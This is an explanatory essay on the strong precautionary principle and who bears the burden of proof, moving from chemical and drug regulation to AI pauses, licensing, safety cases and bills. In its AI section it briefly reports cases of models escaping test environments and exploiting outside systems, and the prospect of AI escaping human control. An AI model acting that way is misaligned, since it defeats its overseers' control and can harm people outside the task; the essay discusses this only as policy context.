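# The strong precautionary principle and the burden of proof in AI regulation

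## What the Wingspread Statement says and what shifting the burden of proof means

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for activities that may cause harm when the science is unsettled. The strong form restricts an activity by default if it poses a serious but uncertain threat, and requires whoever wants to go ahead to show that it is acceptably safe. Environmental lawyers and campaigners developed the idea for chemicals and pollution. Two American law professors have since disagreed about the strong form. Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejected it as paralysing, and Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) defended it. Proposals to make AI developers show safety first would shift the burden of proof in the same way.

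The principle matters most when nobody can show whether an activity is harmful or safe. The activity then continues if the regulator has the burden of proof, but stops or never starts if the company has it. American law, as Sachs described it in 2011, did both. The Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict an industrial chemical, whereas a drug company had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it could sell a drug. A compound with limited toxicity data could therefore be legal to use in frying pans but illegal to sell as a drug, based on the same data.

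### A weekend in Wisconsin

The best-known statement of the strong precautionary principle came out of a meeting held from 23 to 25 January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Racine, Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that tries to use science in the public interest, convened the meeting. SEHN counted 32 participants in its announcement, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They included people from Greenpeace, the Indigenous Environmental Network, the steelworkers' union and the Swedish chemicals inspectorate, along with Gordon Durnil, a Republican lawyer who called precaution a conservative principle.

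Twenty years later, in SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle, A Retrospective* (2018), the organisers said they had been pushed to act by Love Canal, the toxic waste disaster in New York State, and by *Our Stolen Future*, a 1996 book about synthetic chemicals that disrupt hormones. They wanted to know whether a German legal concept, the *Vorsorgeprinzip* or principle of foresight, could help where existing methods had failed. The participants included Konrad von Moltke, who had explained the German concept to a British audience in 1988, and John Peterson Myers, who co-wrote *Our Stolen Future*.

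The Wingspread participants objected largely to procedure. They thought risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt, then left injured people with the hard job of proving which product had injured them.

### The Statement clause by clause

The four-sentence operative part of SEHN's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* applies when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". It does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible. In *The Precautionary Principle in Action*, a handbook for activists that SEHN commissioned, Tickner, Raffensperger and Myers report that some people would add that requirement, and that others object because it would miss small injuries that add up.

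Once there is such a threat, precautionary measures "should be taken". The signatories did not say which measures, or who should take them. The handbook describes measures ranging from intensive study of the problem at the weak end to a ban or phase-out at the strong end, so a reader could accept this clause and still want only research.

The Wingspread Statement calls for action "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The words "some" and "fully" imply that part of the evidence is already in. How much evidence is needed is less clear, and people in SEHN's own circle gave quite different answers. In the network's March 1998 newsletter, *The Precautionary Principle* (Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues, 1998) includes a fact sheet that refers to "substantial scientific evidence of any kind". Its example is smoking, which many people sensibly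 gave up before researchers had conclusively tied it to lung cancer. In the same issue, Joel Tickner summed up the principle as acting on suspicion rather than proof.

The next sentence makes the Statement a strong version of the precautionary principle by placing the burden of proof, "in this context", on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public". Most naturally read, "in this context" ties the burden to the threat in the previous sentence, so a baker does not have to prove anything about bread until someone has pointed to a threat from it.

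The signatories also said that the process must be "open, informed and democratic" and include the people whom the decision may affect. Finally, decision-makers must examine the full range of alternatives, "including no action". American readers would have recognised this requirement, since federal agencies already had to consider a no-action alternative in their environmental impact statements. The clause also changes the question that a regulator asks. Tickner and colleagues want the regulator to ask how much contamination people can avoid and whether people need the activity at all, rather than what level of harm is acceptable, as a risk assessor would. They add that an alternative deserves the same stringent scrutiny as the original proposal, a sensible condition that the Statement does not contain.

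### How Rio differs

Six years earlier, governments had agreed on a milder rule. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The duty applies to states "according to their capabilities", and the text contains nothing about who must prove what.

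The Rio Declaration is the standard example of the weak precautionary principle, the view that a lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to refuse to regulate. Suppose that animal studies suggest a solvent damages the liver. Under Rio, the manufacturer cannot defeat a proposed restriction merely by pointing out that the link is unproven. A minister may still decline to act because the restriction would cost too much, or because the damage would be slight and reversible. Under the Wingspread wording, the studies are enough to call for some measure, and the manufacturer has to provide the evidence needed to lift it.

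Sunstein accepts the weak version and calls it a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. He regards the first Wingspread sentence as slightly more aggressive than Rio, because it only removes Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. Reversing the burden of proof goes further, but he notes that how much further depends on what the party with the burden has to show.

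The Wingspread Statement had a strong predecessor in the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982. Sunstein quotes the charter as saying that activities "should not proceed" while people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Formulations have multiplied since. According to the OECD, scholars have identified at least 19 definitions, and none is universally accepted.

### Stewart's four versions

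The legal scholar Richard Stewart, in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), sorted this crowd into four types, which Sunstein reproduces.

| Version | Rule | Does the proponent bear the burden? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | A lack of scientific certainty does not rule out regulating an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm | No |
| Margin of safety | Regulators leave a margin by holding an activity below even the level at which nobody has found or predicted adverse effects | No |
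| Best available technology | An activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk | Yes |
| Prohibitory | Regulators prohibit an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk | Yes |

Nonpreclusion is roughly the Rio position. A margin of safety can be very cautious without shifting the burden of proof. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that toxicologists usually divide the dose that laboratory animals tolerate by 100 to get an acceptable dose for people. This rule determines where to set a limit, and a regulator who applies it can still carry the whole burden of justifying that limit.

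The two versions that reverse the burden both apply when there is an uncertain potential for substantial harm, and both require the proponent to show that the activity poses no appreciable risk. They differ only in what happens to a proponent who fails. A factory that cannot show its emissions are harmless can keep running under the technology version if it installs the best filters on the market, but must close under the prohibitory version. Both supporters and critics of the strong principle sometimes forget that reversing the burden need not mean a ban.

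Stewart thought that uncertainty in itself gives no reason for precaution, and that the strong versions of the precautionary principle would make society worse off. He argued that regulators should instead account for people's aversion to large harms and for the value of learning more before a risky activity starts.

### Four choices that every burden-shifting rule must make

An official could not apply "the proponent bears the burden of proof" without knowing what triggers the burden, what the default is, what the proponent must show and how convincingly, and who judges the result. The Wingspread Statement leaves most of this open.

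The burden moves to the proponent only after someone gives a reason to think the activity is dangerous. This trigger is in effect a small burden of proof, which in practice falls on whoever raises the alarm. The Wingspread Statement requires only a threat of harm, of any size. Sachs declined to adopt that wording because bans, restrictions and even warning labels can be expensive, and he did not want regulators to impose them for trivial dangers or without credible evidence of a risk. Under his own definition, if a product or activity poses a *serious* threat to people's health or to the environment, the presumption is that regulation applies, even while scientists do not fully understand the threat. The proponent then bears the burden of overcoming that presumption.

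Sunstein attacked a looser version of the strong principle, which calls for regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the economic cost. He allowed that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but described that threshold as minimal. Part of the disagreement between the two men is therefore about how much evidence of risk the principle requires before it applies.

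The **default** is the rule that applies while nothing has been proved either way. It may ban the activity, restrict it or allow it on conditions. Sachs speaks of a default "hold", but also accepts milder defaults such as use restrictions and warnings. Robert Costanza, an economist who took part at Wingspread, suggested a bond, which his fellow participant Peter Montague described in *The Precautionary Principle*, a newsletter reproduced by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy. Before starting, the company would estimate the worst damage its product could do and post a bond for the full amount. It would get the money back with interest as evidence of harmlessness came in, and the bond would pay for any damage the product did. Under this proposal, the default is permission once the bond is posted, but the company still has to prove its product harmless.

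The Statement does not specify any one of these. On one sympathetic reading, it also does not make precaution the starting point for all technology. Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution* found only three tenets in the text and proposed five more, including that precaution should become "the default mode of all technological decision making".

The Wingspread circle did not agree on what proponents must show, or to what standard. SEHN's announcement said that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", and Montague wrote of a burden of proving harmlessness. The newsletter's fact sheet said proponents should demonstrate that a technology was "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative was available. The handbook said they should prove that it would cause no "undue harm". By 2018 SEHN described the task as showing that something is the safest alternative, and paying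 for the damage if that turns out to be wrong.

The Statement does not demand zero risk, although critics have often read the principle as requiring literal harmlessness. Its signatories conceded in the preamble that "human activities may involve hazards", and comparing alternatives would have little point if only a riskless one could pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the demand for absolute certainty as a common misconception, since a proponent has to prove safety only up to some threshold, and the open question is where that threshold lies. Sunstein does, however, quote an advocate of the extreme view, a president of Friends of the Earth who told a Senate subcommittee that society should prevent risky activities until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Sachs rejects such formulations as outliers. He suggests that a legislature could instead require proof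 of "no substantial risk", proof that the benefits outweigh the risks, or compliance with safety standards fixed in advance.

The Wingspread Statement calls for an open and democratic process but does not specify who decides whether the proponent has met the burden of proof. Sachs thinks the literature has mostly neglected this question. He proposes a government gatekeeper, usually working through a system of prior approval such as licensing. The applicant must research the risks and submit the evidence, and must also persuade the agency that this evidence meets the legal standard, which even a conscientious applicant could fail to do.

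### Two ways of being wrong

Any such rule will produce two kinds of mistakes. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, antivirus software can block a harmless program, which is a wrongful restriction, or let a malicious program run, which is a wrongful permission. Statisticians usually start by assuming that there is no effect to find, so they call a false alarm a Type I error and a missed danger a Type II error.

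Suppose that 10 programs in every 1,000 are malicious. On a strict setting, the scanner catches all 10 but also blocks 60 harmless programs. On a lax setting, it blocks only 2 harmless programs but misses 4 malicious ones. Which setting is better depends on how much a blocked tax program harms the user compared with a stolen password. Only a better scanner would reduce both kinds of mistake at once.

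Scientists normally try hardest to avoid false alarms, because a false finding can distort later work for years, while a missed one only slows progress. Regulators may have reason to reverse that priority, because a substance they wrongly believe to be safe continues to hurt people. In Sachs's account, the strong principle aims above all to avoid permitting something harmful. He accepts that some regulation will therefore come too early or respond to a danger that later proves smaller than it looked.

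The burden of proof corresponds to what an antivirus scanner does with a file it cannot classify. If it quarantines unknown files, the developer has to get the program certified. If it runs them, the user discovers whether they are harmful. The standard of proof determines how many files count as unknown. Most harmless programs pass a modest standard, so the default rarely matters. If the standard is so demanding that almost nothing passes, a quarantine rule meant for doubtful cases blocks nearly everything.

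## Sunstein's case against the strong principle and Sachs's defence of it

Blocking a product before anyone knows whether it is harmful or useful protects people if it is harmful, but hurts them if it is useful. Sunstein based his 2003 attack on the strong precautionary principle on the second possibility. He argued that anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to reject every option, including the ban its supporters wanted. He thought this was a more basic fault than the ones other critics had raised, which were that the principle would cost too much or hold back progress.

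### The paralysis argument

Sunstein attacks a loose version of the principle, in which even a speculative risk is enough to call for regulation. But regulation can create such risks too, so the principle counts against regulating, against leaving the activity alone, and against any compromise between the two.

How serious this problem is depends on how often regulation is dangerous, and Sunstein thinks it nearly always is, to some degree. A restriction may deprive people of something that would have kept them alive, or push them towards a worse substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Even a restriction with neither effect costs money, and some economists think that lost income shortens lives. Sunstein cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending and another of a death for every $15 million.

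He does not accept either figure as established, but a rule that requires action on speculative evidence must take them into account. In 2001 American officials debated whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. At one death for every $7.25 million spent, the expense alone could cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells containing more arsenic. Because either limit might lead to deaths, a regulator who must guard against every possible death cannot choose either.

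Drug approval is the most familiar case. Long trials keep dangerous drugs from patients, but they also delay useful ones, a problem known as drug lag. Suppose that a new heart drug will prevent 1,000 deaths a year if it works and cause 3,000 a year if it is toxic, and that a two-year trial would settle which. Releasing the drug now risks causing 6,000 deaths over those two years, while holding it back risks failing to prevent 2,000. Patients as a group do better to wait only if the chance of toxicity is above one in four. The principle as Sunstein defines it makes no use of this probability and rules out both choices, because each carries a possible risk of death.

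Someone might still choose the trial because 6,000 deaths are worse than 2,000. That person is applying a different rule, comparing worst cases, which does give an answer.

### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Sunstein argues that the principle forbids everything, and that many people still find it useful because they look at only some of the risks. He draws on psychology to say which risks they miss.

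Sunstein starts with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In experiments, people who had been given a coffee mug valued it far more highly than people who had not. People see a new drug's side effects as a loss from the status quo, but they see a cure that never arrives as only a missed gain, so they give it less attention. Believing that nature is benign strengthens this bias, because it makes human intervention seem the main source of danger. Sunstein cites an estimate that human sources caused only 25 of the 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England from ionising radiation.

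People also judge a hazard by how easily they can recall an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. When an outcome is frightening enough, they may barely consider its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the medians at the same probabilities were $7 and $10.

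The last mechanism, which Sunstein considers the largest, is neglect of the wider system. When the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner had people manage a simulated region, many of them, including professionals, fixed one problem and caused another, for example by adding cattle until the land was overgrazed. Similarly, parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools even though experts thought the risk was tiny. They changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks.

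These findings explain how someone could apply the principle while overlooking half of the risks. They do not establish that legislators who adopted precautionary laws did so, and the psychological evidence is mixed. Sunstein grants that people are also short-sighted and unrealistically optimistic, and so miss many low-level risks. The legal scholar David Dana, whom Sachs cites, argues that precaution corrects a bias against accepting a certain loss now to avoid an uncertain one later. Sunstein replies that this correction helps little when there are environmental risks on both sides, as with nuclear power.

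Sunstein still accepts the weak principle, and thinks regulators should match their response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence controls. He also favours cheap measures against uncertain risks if they do not cause much public fear, and thought the facts warranted aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. His remedy is for regulators to consider all the risks of both acting and not acting.

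### Sachs's reply

Sachs thinks that Sunstein refuted a caricature of the strong principle. Few advocates want regulation for every possible risk, and Sachs's own version applies only to serious threats. This limit helps with Sunstein's weaker examples, such as the chance that water bills will shorten lives, which is too speculative to trigger the principle. It helps less with a drug for a fatal disease, where the harm from delay may be as serious and as well documented as the harm from the drug.

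For those cases, Sachs draws an analogy with medical licensing. Requiring a licence keeps untrained people from performing surgery, but it also limits the supply of doctors. About 65 million Americans lived in areas short of health professionals, which needed more than 16,000 additional primary care doctors. Lives are at risk either way, yet all fifty states require a licence, and he doubts anyone would call requiring a licence and not requiring one equally precautionary.

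The licensing analogy shows that legislators can choose a default even when both choices are dangerous. But the choice to license seems easy because most people already believe that untrained surgeons would do more harm than the shortage does. They have weighed the risks roughly as Sunstein recommends. Sunstein anticipated this kind of defence and said that the principle becomes much less distinctive once its supporters amend it to allow for weighing. Sachs's version remains distinctive only because the proponent has to produce the evidence and loses if it is inconclusive.

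That is still a substantial rule, and Sachs points out that American law has used it for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a supposed antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide had poisoned more than a hundred people. At first, an application took effect unless the agency objected. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and the agency has had to approve it, so a drug stays off the market if officials do nothing.

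Pesticide manufacturers face a similar rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires more than 100 studies and tests from applicants, who must show that a product will not have "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Operators of hazardous waste sites, large sources of air pollution and nuclear power plants also need permission before they start.

These laws do not demand zero risk. Some also allow for costs and benefits. Sunstein quotes the pesticide statute's definition of "unreasonable", which explicitly includes them. The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, goes further by making the manufacturer do the analysis. Substances of "very high concern" must leave the market after a set date unless the manufacturer shows either that it can control the risks adequately or that the benefits exceed the risks and no suitable substitute exists. The European Commission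 expected about 1,500 of 30,000 registered chemicals to fall into this category.

Legislators can also write exceptions for the harms that a restriction would cause. The FDA, for example, has faster tracks for important new drugs. Critics of precaution often cite DDT, since banning the pesticide could let malaria spread. Sachs notes that the countries that negotiated a global ban exempted any party that registered its intention to keep using DDT against mosquitoes. This exception answers the objection, but only because the negotiators already knew that a ban could worsen malaria. Legislators would have more trouble writing an exception for a product that does not exist yet.

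Sachs also does not want to apply the principle everywhere. An earthquake or an epidemic has no proponent who could bear the burden of proof. Prior approval also takes money and expert staff, and it can protect established firms from competition. He thinks lawsuits and insurance deal well enough with chainsaws and skydiving, where the danger is obvious and the injured person knows whom to sue. The case for prior approval is stronger if the harm is widespread, slow to appear or hard to trace, or if the company could not pay for it.

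### Asbestos and the Toxic Substances Control Act

Chemicals fit that description, and Sachs uses them to show what happens when the regulator has the burden. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to prove "unreasonable risk", and in 35 years the agency did so for only five chemicals. It had ordered tests on about 200 of the 84,000 chemicals in its inventory. Manufacturers had to submit any safety data they had on a new chemical but did not have to gather any, and only 15% of their notices contained health or safety information. A company that tested its product risked finding evidence that the agency or an injured customer could use against it.

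In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a known carcinogen. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because the law required the "least burdensome" adequate remedy and the agency had not analysed the costs and benefits of measures short of a ban. By 2011 the agency had still not restricted another existing chemical under that part of the law. Sunstein instead uses the ban as one of his examples of a precaution that creates new risks, because the court had noted that many of the likely substitutes for asbestos were also known to cause cancer.

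The Act was a poor test of the burden of proof alone, because the EPA also had to compare a series of alternatives and then defend its work before sceptical judges. A regulator could bear the burden under much easier conditions.

Congress created something closer to those conditions in 2016, when it amended the Act. For existing chemicals, it removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering cost, although cost still matters when the agency chooses a restriction. It also let the agency demand tests by order, without a full rulemaking. The EPA still has to establish the risk. The manufacturer of a new chemical could previously go ahead if the agency did nothing for 90 days, but must now wait for the agency to make a finding.

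In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported into the United States. The agency still bore the burden of proof, which suggests that the other obstacles had caused much of the earlier failure. Sachs's point about incentives still holds, because a manufacturer that does not have to prove anything has little reason to pay for research.

### What drug approval costs and prevents

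Sachs's examples refute the claim that nobody can operate a burden-shifting rule, but he offers less evidence on whether such rules do more good than harm. He observes that the United States built the world's most innovative and profitable drug industry under FDA review. But the industry might have been even more productive under a looser rule, and nobody can count the drugs that companies never developed.

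In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman fitted a statistical model, based mainly on market size, to the number of new drugs introduced each year from 1948 to 1962. He then extended it to the years after Congress tightened the rules. The model predicted that introductions would continue at about their old rate of 40 a year, but the actual figure was about 16. Peltzman found little gain from keeping ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

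The number of new drugs may also have fallen in those years because researchers had used up the easier discoveries, and because the thalidomide disaster had made companies and doctors more careful. Peltzman measured what the 1962 amendments added to a system that already screened drugs for safety. That system had kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the American market. His result therefore counts against the added requirement to prove effectiveness much more than against prior approval as a whole.

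*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, examined the standard of proof for new drugs. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They used American data on deaths and disability to compare the harm from approving a bad drug with the harm from rejecting a good one, then calculated the threshold that would minimise the expected total harm for each disease. The best threshold was roughly 24–28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, and between 1% and 2% for prostate cancer, stricter than the conventional 2.5%.

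These thresholds depend on how the authors valued each kind of harm and do not measure lives lost or saved. They suggest that one standard of proof can be much too strict for some patients and slightly too lax for others, even when the burden always falls on the company. This supports Sunstein's insistence on weighing both risks. It also fits Sachs's framework, in which a legislature can vary the standard without giving up prior approval.

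### Versions confined to catastrophe

Calculations like these need probabilities, and for some threats nobody has any. The economist Frank Knight distinguished such uncertainty from risk, where the odds are known. One rule for choosing under uncertainty is maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because maximin ranks the options against one another, it cannot forbid them all, unlike the principle that Sunstein attacked in 2003.

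Applied without limits, it gives silly answers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that regulators should use it as a precautionary principle only under four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

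1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people who had no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner thought climate change met his conditions too, since the damage might be catastrophic and the world economy could manage the cost of preventing it. His conditions do not specify who has to prove that they hold, so a regulator could adopt his rule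 and still bear the burden of proof.

Sunstein had doubts about this approach in 2003. He said that anyone who meant maximin should defend it explicitly, and warned that it would draw resources towards the hazards people understood least. By 2005, in his book *Laws of Fear*, he was willing to support an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" if the costs were not huge and the money was not needed for more pressing problems. Sachs objected that under these conditions the principle would rarely apply, because preventing a catastrophe nearly always costs a lot.

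Sunstein is more sympathetic to maximin in the 2024 article. He rejects the common objection that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it, because the objection assumes probabilities that nobody has in these cases. He also rejects the view of economists such as Milton Friedman that people can always be treated as if they assigned a probability to everything. He notes that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, and that this does not mean the dogs know the odds.

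Sunstein objects mainly to Gardiner's second condition. If people give up almost nothing by avoiding the worst case, the advice to avoid it is sound but trivial. In real disputes, including those over climate change and artificial intelligence, people care a great deal about what they would give up. He also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can often say that a probability lies between, for example, 1% and 5%.

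Sunstein would therefore ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can sometimes answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a society that can easily absorb the loss has good reason to allow it. If lives were at stake in the worst case and the possible gain were modest, Sunstein would find maximin much more attractive.

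## Proposals that would make AI developers show safety first

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of a new AI model comes from the company that built it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that developers run themselves or buy from assessors they choose. A regulator who had to prove a model was dangerous would depend on its developer for much of the evidence, and the developer would have little reason to look for it.

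Developers earn the revenue from an early release, while an accident could hurt people who gain nothing from the release. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that "no industry gets to police itself" when she and two colleagues announced a federal bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Advocates also worry that regulators could act too late. A regulator can ban a solvent after it injures workers and limit the damage, but if an AI system escaped human control, there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake. Smaller failures can be permanent too, since a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Future of Life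 Institute (FLI), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. FLI is a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. These cases help make a serious threat credible, which Sachs requires before the burden of proof shifts, but they are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

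These arguments support different parts of a burden-shifting rule. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to make the developer produce evidence, but a law can let the government order tests and still require the government to prove the danger, as Congress did for existing chemicals in 2016. The profit motive is a reason to let outsiders judge the evidence. Only the fear of irreversible harm directly supports holding a model back while the evidence is inconclusive.

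### Pauses and the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories thought developers should build powerful systems only once people were "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and that this confidence should increase with the size of the possible effects. That amounts to a burden of proof with a rising standard, but the pause could have ended after six months even if no one had shown that more powerful systems were safe. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but the major laboratories did not pause.

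FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which FLI defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed end date. It would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

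Unlike the Wingspread signatories, the FLI signatories did not name who bears the burden of proof, but the effect is similar because unsettled science counts against would-be developers. The FLI text is stricter in other ways. Under the Wingspread wording, someone must first point to a threat, and the response can be mild. The FLI signatories treat the threat as established for a whole class of technology and call for a ban, which puts them close to Stewart's prohibitory version of the precautionary principle. Russell said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The prohibition is conditional, but nobody could lawfully build superintelligence while it lasted.

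It is unclear how much safety the first condition requires. Bengio wrote that scientists must work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a far stricter standard than acceptable safety. Requiring consensus also lets a sizeable minority of doubters keep the ban in place when most of their colleagues think the evidence is good enough. The text does not specify which body would decide whether a consensus exists.

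Public buy-in has less to do with proof. The Wingspread signatories wanted each decision made democratically, whereas the FLI text makes public support a separate condition, so the public could block a system that every scientist considered safe. In an FLI poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure does not establish this, because someone could reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first under sensible rules.

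The signatories argue that controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education could provide the benefits people want without superintelligence, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari called "completely unnecessary". Their argument resembles Wingspread's clause on alternatives. If they are right, a ban comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care relatively little about the gains they give up, though Sunstein doubts that AI meets this condition.

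### Licences in law and in practice

Under a licensing system, an official decides when the evidence is good enough. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, said on Fox Business that an executive order might cover AI models that could create vulnerabilities. Companies would release these models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to a press article that the advocacy group Encode reposted. Taken literally, this would be a strong precautionary rule. In the same week, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

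The order of 2 June was much milder. It led to a voluntary framework for the most capable new models and stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

By then the government was in effect licensing models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had allowed OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

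The Center, a liberal think tank, infers that after Anthropic's experience no company would treat such a request as optional. That is plausible, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also describes the administration's current approach as effectively prior approval. But the Center's case rests mainly on two episodes, one of which involved models already in public use. It is also unclear who had the burden of proof. OpenAI may have had to persuade officials that GPT-5.6 was safe, or only to wait while they looked for problems.

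According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without prior approval and would have independent organisations verify its safety. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on 3 December 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the current federal bills, it is the closest to the approval rule for drugs.

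### Safety cases and other required demonstrations

In several dangerous industries, licensing agencies judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases, and an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its case.

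The developer of a public AI chatbot might start by claiming that it will not help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each, such as a trial in which novices using the chatbot did no better than novices using a search engine. If the chatbot did help them, the developer would need a different argument, perhaps that its filters stop such requests. It could cite tests in which outsiders tried to get past the filters, and argue that its security would prevent thieves from copying the model and removing them.

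A reviewer would then look for gaps. The novices may have been poorly motivated, or the outsiders may have had only a week. Under a burden-shifting rule, the reviewer can reject the case because one step lacks support, without showing that the model is dangerous.

A safety case becomes a form of prior approval only if someone outside the company can refuse permission to release the system. A company that reviews its own safety case has no real burden of proof, because it can always decide in its own favour. A consultant it hires may find faults but usually cannot stop the release.

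A Hawaii bill, SB 2923, would have required developers to show that their products were safe, but it did not specify a safety case. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Hawaii Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation Act* (2026), nobody could deploy an AI product in the state without giving a new office "affirmative proof establishing the product's safety". Developers of riskier products would face a higher burden. The basic duty would apply to every AI product, from a spam filter to a frontier model. The bill is also vague about who decides whether a product can be deployed, because the heading of the main clause refers to "prior written approval" but the clause only requires developers to submit their proof.

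Senator Mike Gabbard introduced Hawaii's SB 2923 in January 2026, and Legilist's *SB 2923* (2026) records no action after the bill was referred to committees on 30 January. In 2024, two committees deferred a bill with the same summary, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2572* (2024). Hawaii's governor signed a different law, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), in July 2026.

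### Three federal proposals that divide the burden

Other proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model without requiring a licence for every release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on one that Senate negotiators were drafting in September. The bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge that decision in court.

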